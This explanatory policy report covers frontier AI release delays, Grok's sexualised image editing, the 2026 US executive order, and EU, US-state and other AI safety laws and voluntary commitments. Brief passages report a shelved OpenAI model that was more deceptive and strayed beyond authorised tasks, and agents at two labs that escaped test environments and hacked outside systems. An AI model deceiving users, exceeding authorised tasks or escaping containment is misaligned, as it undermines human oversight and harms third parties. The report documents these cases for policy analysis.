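### Delays for other reasons

Anthropic announced a second delay in the same essay, though Johnson's article treats the two as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

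This delay is partly a measure against misuse, because better security for the weights would help stop thieves from misusing the model. It comes much earlier than the release pause, before the company has a model to test. A developer that waits at this stage avoids spending money on a model it can't yet protect and being tempted to release it.

The delay also required Anthropic to reassign staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one day's trading can't show how investors would react to a longer delay.

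OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, had less to do with misuse. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Better checks on users would not have solved those problems. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

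### Grok's image editing

The companies in these cases acted before a general release, but Grok, the AI model on the social network X, was limited only after people had been harmed. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs by asking Grok. Users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Some of the images showed children.

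The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. At that rate, each day's delay in a rollback would allow roughly 270,000 more images, whereas a one-day delay may not matter much when attacks are rare.

X limited the feature twice. On 9 January 2026 it restricted Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then create the images, and users were easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still create them. The separate Grok app also remained available without a subscription. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where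 they were illegal.

The second limit went further because it targeted the harmful use directly, but it was still incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok in the following weeks and found that its public account had largely stopped producing such images. However, the chatbot still complied with most of their private requests, even when they said the person in the photograph had not agreed.

A developer following NIST's guidelines would have tested for this misuse before launch. Testers could have done so without creating illegal images of children, for example by asking the model to edit photographs of consenting adults. A release to a few thousand users might also have exposed the problem before millions had access, but only if the company was watching for it and prepared to stop the release.

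### The executive order of June 2026

The US federal government has set up a process for examining some models before release, but developers don't have to use it. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design the process.

The order covers models with advanced cyber abilities. Agencies first had to develop classified tests of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can also choose those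 partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come before a public one. Suppose Heron's developer gives the government access on 1 March. Selected security companies and hospitals might get the model on 31 March, and the public some time later. The order doesn't specify how long these partners should have the model before the public does. It calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so organisations with small security budgets could be among the early users.

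The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and doesn't specify what should happen if the tests show that a model is dangerous. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for new models. If officials warned Heron's developer that the model would help attackers break into power stations, the developer could still release it.

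An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A shorter period burdens developers less, but it also limits what the government can do. Thirty days may be enough to run tests and repair a few urgent flaws, but probably not for every hospital and utility to install the repairs.

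Law firms largely agree on the order's significance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their schedules, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

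### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. But it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with staff from leading technology companies.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the White House's vetting framework who said it would not apply to models with open weights. The article notes that open models were not yet as capable as the best US models. Checking them first might therefore be a poor use of the government's time. But a check before release matters most for open models, because no one can withdraw them if they prove dangerous. An exemption for models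 below a set level of ability would make more sense than one for all open models, because it would stop covering an open model that reached that level.

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Publishing them could reveal what officials know about weaknesses in important systems, and developers could train models to do well or badly on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules for taking part secret. A small developer can't plan for a review if only its larger rivals have seen the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups from both the left and the right called for the framework to be published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models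 remains hidden*.

### Who can compel a delay

For most models in the United States, the company's executives and board decide whether to delay a release. The June order gives federal officials no power to require a delay. Amodei has proposed that Congress pass a law letting the federal AI standards centre decide when a pause is warranted.

California could sue a large developer for releasing a model after promising, in its published safety framework, not to release models above a certain level of risk. This gives the developer a reason to wait, but doesn't require it to get permission before a release.

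Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Other governments can block a service within their borders. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, while X was still changing its limits. A national block can be quick, but some users will get round it by hiding their location, and it doesn't stop people elsewhere from making images of the country's citizens.

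Private companies can also force a delay. A cloud provider can refuse to run a model that breaks its terms, and an app store can remove an app until its maker adds safeguards. Their influence depends on how much the developer needs them, so they have much less over a company that owns its data centres and reaches users through its own website.

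## Which measures are already required by law?

At the start of December 2026, two laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose models were in force in Europe and the United States: the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's most demanding duties start a year later. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

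### Who sets the standard

These laws differ most in who decides how safe a model has to be. Suppose Heron's developer writes in its safety framework that it won't release a model able to help with biological weapons unless its safeguards stop at least 80% of harmful requests in a test. The safeguards stop 85%, and the company releases Heron. Under a law that requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the release is legal. An official who thinks 80% is recklessly low can't penalise the company, because the company set the standard. If a regulator had set the standard at 95%, the release would be illegal even though it complied with the framework.

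When the law holds companies to standards they set themselves, they have a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely. Suppose a rival of Heron's developer promises 95%, reaches 92% and releases its model anyway. The rival has broken the law and Heron's developer hasn't, although the rival's model is better protected.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing fast. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them.

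Some laws fall between the two types. They set a broad standard, such as "adequate" security. The company first decides what that standard requires, and a regulator can later disagree. The EU's law mostly works this way.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Examples in the preamble include deliberate misuse, lower barriers to making weapons, and cyberattacks.

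The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁵. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ and about fifteen were between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

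A developer whose model poses systemic risk has four duties in addition to the documentation and copyright rules that apply more widely:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- give the model and the computers that hold it adequate protection against intruders.

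Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove any of these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only if they pose no systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The government sets the standard for all four duties, but the Act contains no figures, such as how many harmful requests a model's filters must stop. Heron's developer therefore has to decide what counts as adequate mitigation and be ready to defend that decision to the Commission.

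### What signing the Code of Practice involves

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives more detail for developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

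Heron's developer would estimate each risk, partly by testing the model, and compare the result with criteria it had written in advance. If the risk was acceptable, the developer could go ahead. If not, it would have to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. It would normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The public would get only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

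Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators. According to CSIS, they are exempt if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or if they can't find qualified experts. The AI Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation, and industry objected that the code went further than the law.

The company therefore writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But it has to justify them to the AI Office, and a company that meets lenient criteria may still breach the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk. The code also carries less legal weight than a formal European technical standard would. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, while a company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance but gets no such presumption.

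The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta did not sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, and that companies that had not signed might receive more requests for information.

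### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties with fines. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to act in stages. If it suspected that criminals could easily get past Heron's safeguards, it could first demand the developer's documents. If those weren't enough to resolve its suspicion, it could evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the service or to the source code. It could then require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it.

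The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 15% of turnover for a developer with €100 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

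### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

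These were not cases of misuse, but they raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model before its release, and the answer affects misuse too. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion means the Commission has no authority over the companies' tests.

The Commission could still argue that the Act covers an escape before release. The duty to mitigate systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that wording would have little effect if the law didn't apply before release. The exclusion is also harder to invoke if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale. An argument that may be weaker is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could include an agent breaking into another company's live systems. The Act defines such testing as a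 trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

If a dishonest employee used an unreleased version of Heron to rob a bank, or thieves stole its weights, the Commission might be unable, on the broad reading of the exclusion, to penalise the developer for the poor security that allowed it. The US state laws avoid this uncertainty because they expressly require large developers to address risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights.

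### California's SB 53

In California, the main duty is to publish a framework and follow it. A State Assembly analysis called the bill that created this duty "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept this requirement.

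The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents. The developer must explain its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't prescribe one. For instance, a company could explain that it seldom uses outside assessors.

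The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this wording, Heron's developer could lower its threshold from 80% to 70% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change up to four weeks later. The law doesn't require the explanation to be convincing, though publishing it might embarrass the company.

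One rule sets a standard that companies can't choose for themselves. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If tests showed that Heron's filters stopped 60% of harmful requests and the company published a figure of 85%, it would break this rule no matter how weak its framework was.

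The narrow definition of catastrophic risk used for incident reports also limits what the framework has to cover. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could cause harm on the required scale. It doesn't cover sexual images of children or adults, or an attack on a hospital network in which a gang directs Heron step by step, because there people are overseeing the model. A developer may include these harms in its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

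The law also sets a baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Heron's developer could argue that its model's advice on pathogens was harmless because a textbook gave the same advice, but not because a rival's model did.

Operations used in both the original training run and later training count toward the threshold of 10²⁶. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build Heron and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law would apply. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover as one of the most important decisions in putting the law into effect.

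Penalties under SB 53 are smaller than in Europe. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of a year's revenue, though penalties for several violations could add up. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. New York and Illinois also limited their main penalties to large developers.

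SB 53 gives more protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also order the developer to pay a winning employee's lawyers' fees.

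### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally chose a government-set standard. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. CSIS reports that an early version also required outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition. The final law contains neither requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026.

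The final act closely follows California's. It has the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten topics for the framework, which developers must describe "in detail". A repeated violation can cost up to $3 million, three times California's maximum. Unlike California's law, it does not protect employees who report dangers.

New York's main addition is a permanent supervisor, the new office that will also receive incident reports. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

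This is a form of registration, which is much weaker than a licence. The office can require a complete and accurate statement, but the act gives it no power to reject one because the model is dangerous. It can make rules that require more reporting and publication, such as a report after an incident, but it would be hard to use that power to set a maximum level of risk.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

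Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports that it was the first in the country to require yearly independent audits. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in two steps. On 1 January 2027 developers must begin reporting incidents within 72 hours and publishing information about new models, and large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement. On 1 January 2028 large developers must have a published framework and start hiring auditors. If a company becomes a large developer later, the audit duty applies after 90 days. The maximum penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is itself a violation. The act also protects employees who report dangers, much as California's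 does.

Illinois law sets several rules for auditors that the White House accord lacks. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

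It is less clear whether a firm could charge Heron's developer for advice on safeguards and then audit those safeguards. A consulting contract might count as a financial interest, but the act doesn't define the term. It does require the report to disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

The auditor checks compliance with the act, and so judges the company against its own standard. If Heron promises in its framework to stop 80% of harmful requests, the auditor can check that the company ran the test, got a genuine result and followed its own rule. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and can recommend improvements, but has no authority to raise the 80% to 95% or to block a release.

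Illinois also set a stricter condition for accepting federal rules in place of its own. All three states let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal law or guidance document, but in California and New York this covers only incident reporting. Illinois allows a federal substitute for the whole act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

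### California's new laws of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed California's SB 813, which creates a system for independent organisations to assess AI models but does not make assessment compulsory. The law takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

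Neither law requires Heron's developer to hire an assessor. The two laws may still help the Illinois law work, because auditors who meet California's standards would be natural candidates to carry out the audits that Illinois will require in 2028.

On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order binds the agencies but places no immediate duty on developers. Regulations could eventually introduce government-set standards, though agencies can only make rules within the powers legislators have given them. Newsom announced another group of measures, centred on protections for workers (Governor of California, 2026, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*).

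### The laws compared

The table shows what each law requires of a large developer whose model is above that law's threshold. "Own framework" means the company must do what it promised in its published framework.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois | EU: AI Act | EU: Code of Practice (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Same as the Act |
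| Testing | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework | Yes | Yes, with detailed methods |
| Disclosure | Public framework and model reports | Same, plus a statement to the state | Same as New York, plus audit reports | Mostly to regulators and firms that build on the model | Full reports to the AI Office, some public summaries |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with deadlines |
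| Internal governance | Describe it; channel for staff reports | Describe it | Describe it; channel for staff reports | Not specified | Yes, with assigned roles |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Delay or withdrawal | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework | The Commission can order it | Yes, if risk exceeds the company's criteria |
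| Who sets the safety standard | The company | The company | The company | Government, in broad terms | The company, subject to the Act |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, sees the three state laws as parts of one system that is surprisingly close to the AI Act. The laws share definitions, and a developer could use much the same framework in all three states and in Europe. But CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider range of harm. The Commission can also reject a company's judgement and order a model off the market, and no official in the three states has an equivalent power under these acts.

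Heron's developer can choose its own threshold for biological weapons and satisfy all three states by keeping to it. If the developer sells Heron in Europe, it must also be able to persuade the Commission that the threshold is good enough.

### Federal law and sexual images

Congress hasn't passed a frontier model law, but the federal government can restrict a model under older powers. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive blocking people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Ten days earlier, President Trump's executive order had made government testing before release voluntary. Export controls can keep a dangerous model from foreign users, but they don't require the developer to improve its safeguards for Americans.

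The frontier laws also do little about sexual images, which other laws address more directly. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to a social network that displays images made with Heron, but it doesn't require Heron's developer to stop the model from producing them.

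The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission used it to open an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, before the Commission's powers to fine developers under the AI Act took effect. The Digital Services Act applied because the same company ran both the model and the network on which the model's images spread. It would usually not cover a developer that only sells a model to other businesses.

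### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

**The United Kingdom** has no law specifically for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. Other laws apply to some misuse. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime, and the Online Safety Act requires many online services to deal with illegal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X under the act in January 2026 over images generated by Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

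**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach, so companies don't set the standard entirely by themselves. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

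**China** relies more on government-set standards than any of the other countries does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. If it finds people using the service for illegal activity, it must warn them, restrict their access or cut them off, and report them.

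A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical pass marks, which the Western laws lack. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything. The questions mainly concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech, so a high score is little evidence of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. China's official guidance covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks but sets no comparable pass mark for them.

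## Do companies keep voluntary promises, and do legal duties work better?

The most thorough check of a voluntary AI pledge so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the pledge. One question was whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the question asked. News reports and leaks did not count.

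Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the pledge caused many of the disagreements. For instance, a promise to protect children could mean either stopping a model from producing sexual images of them or monitoring how young children use it.

On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

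The overall average overstates how well companies did on misuse. They earned 92% of the points for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies whose models produce neither got the points automatically. Without the four labelling questions, the overall average falls to 47%. On the four promises most relevant to criminals and hostile states, companies earned about 38% of the points.

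| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk named in the pledge |
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company got a point for joining a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protecting unreleased weights | 17% or 23% | No company except possibly Palantir earned all three points |
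| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Ten other companies scored zero, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia. Some of these zeros mean little because several signatories mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

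The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. All six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the high scores. The Forum's members include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have more staff to test models and write about the tests.

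### What a low score means

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. If Heron's developer protected its weights well but kept the details secret so that thieves couldn't study them, it would score zero for that protection. A rival that published a page about its strict access rules could earn a point even if its staff ignored them.

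The researchers also gave credit for partial efforts. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. In other cases the researchers rejected a company's claim. Salesforce, for example, said it rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

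Secrecy probably doesn't explain all the low scores for security. At least one company had disclosed something about each of the three practices, so others could presumably have done so without helping thieves. Anthropic went further and published a page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done. Outsiders can see from such a page which claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company kept its promises.

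### The 2026 grades

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

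| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The experts included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so a different panel might have graded a company one grade higher or lower.

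The overall grades cover much more than misuse, including military contracts and plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could prevent misuse well and still lose marks for rejecting that policy. The columns for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to misuse, though they also cover other risks.

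The institute did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Like the earlier study, the index therefore does not show whether companies have kept one of the most important promises against misuse.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

A promise to publish something is easier to check. The first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit was held in Paris in February 2025.

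In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from ten of the 16 companies that signed at the summit. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Magic and Nvidia, which signed after the summit, had also published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 of 20 signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

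A company can meet the deadline for publishing a framework and then ignore the framework. Even a company that follows its framework may learn little from the tests it promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that voluntary commitments have helped make such tests more common, but that methods for measuring models' abilities and risks are still at an early stage.

The published frameworks also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic's the highest. These scores measure how much each framework commits a company to do, so a company could get a low score and still follow its framework fully.

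### How the promises changed

Companies can also rewrite their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

The same revisions added 173 new commitments, which the 75% figure excludes. If every addition counted as a strengthening, about 48% of the changes would be weakenings. Some additions may matter little, so a fair figure is probably between 48% and 75%.

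In their own accounts of the revisions, companies fully identified only 36% of the changes. They left 70% of weakenings partly or wholly unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings. That difference nearly vanished when Zhu counted only changes that a company had not mentioned even in general terms. Companies apparently announced changes on a subject without making clear that their promise was now weaker.

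Zhu used Anthropic's Claude for the first round of classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. Later rounds by other Claude models supported the main results, but those models could make the same mistakes as the first.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training. Before February 2026, the company wrote in its framework that if a model in training became capable enough to need its stronger security standard, ASL-3, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". This was partly a promise about misuse, because the standard protects the model's weights against theft.

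The version released that month replaces a promise that depended on Anthropic's own security with a narrower one that depends partly on its competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

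Anthropic announced this change and said it was adopting commitments that were difficult but achievable. In its long explanation, the company fully identified only 28 of the revision's 86 substantive changes. For example, it did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of the framework, so a reader relying on an old copy can easily get the current promise wrong.

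In November 2026, nine months after dropping its stronger promise, Anthropic still delayed its next training run and paused general releases of new frontier models. A company can choose to pause even after weakening its promise, although the weaker promise makes it harder to hold the company to a pause.

Meta's 2026 revision strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. One passage on high-risk models was both strengthened and weakened. The earlier version required Meta to implement mitigations "to reduce risk to moderate levels". The new version requires mitigations to be "defined, implemented and validated", with strong evidence that they withstand attacks. Under this rule, Heron's developer could no longer rely on a filter that nobody had tried to bypass.

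The same passage also changed its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu classified the passage as weaker overall. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier version could be read as allowing release once the risk had fallen to a moderate level.

**Google DeepMind's** revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 was more clearly an improvement. It strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11. The previous revision had strengthened 7 and weakened 17, so the direction of one revision doesn't reliably predict the direction of the next.

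### California's first year

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law seems to have had little effect on how many companies publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with frameworks just before the law took effect, and Zhu also found 12 in September 2026.

This is less surprising given the law's opening findings. As quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, they state that major developers had "already voluntarily" made frameworks an industry practice. The legislature objected that reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient.

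There are more signs that legal duties affect the documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without a threshold, it is hard to prove that a company released a model it had promised to withhold.

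Anthropic also created a separate compliance framework, parts of which follow SB 53 almost word for word. Its list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the described changes against the earlier texts.

In one case, a legal minimum seems to have weakened a voluntary commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework "every six months". The February 2026 version changed this to "at least every twelve months", which the company said was to match its regulatory obligations. SB 53 requires a review every year.

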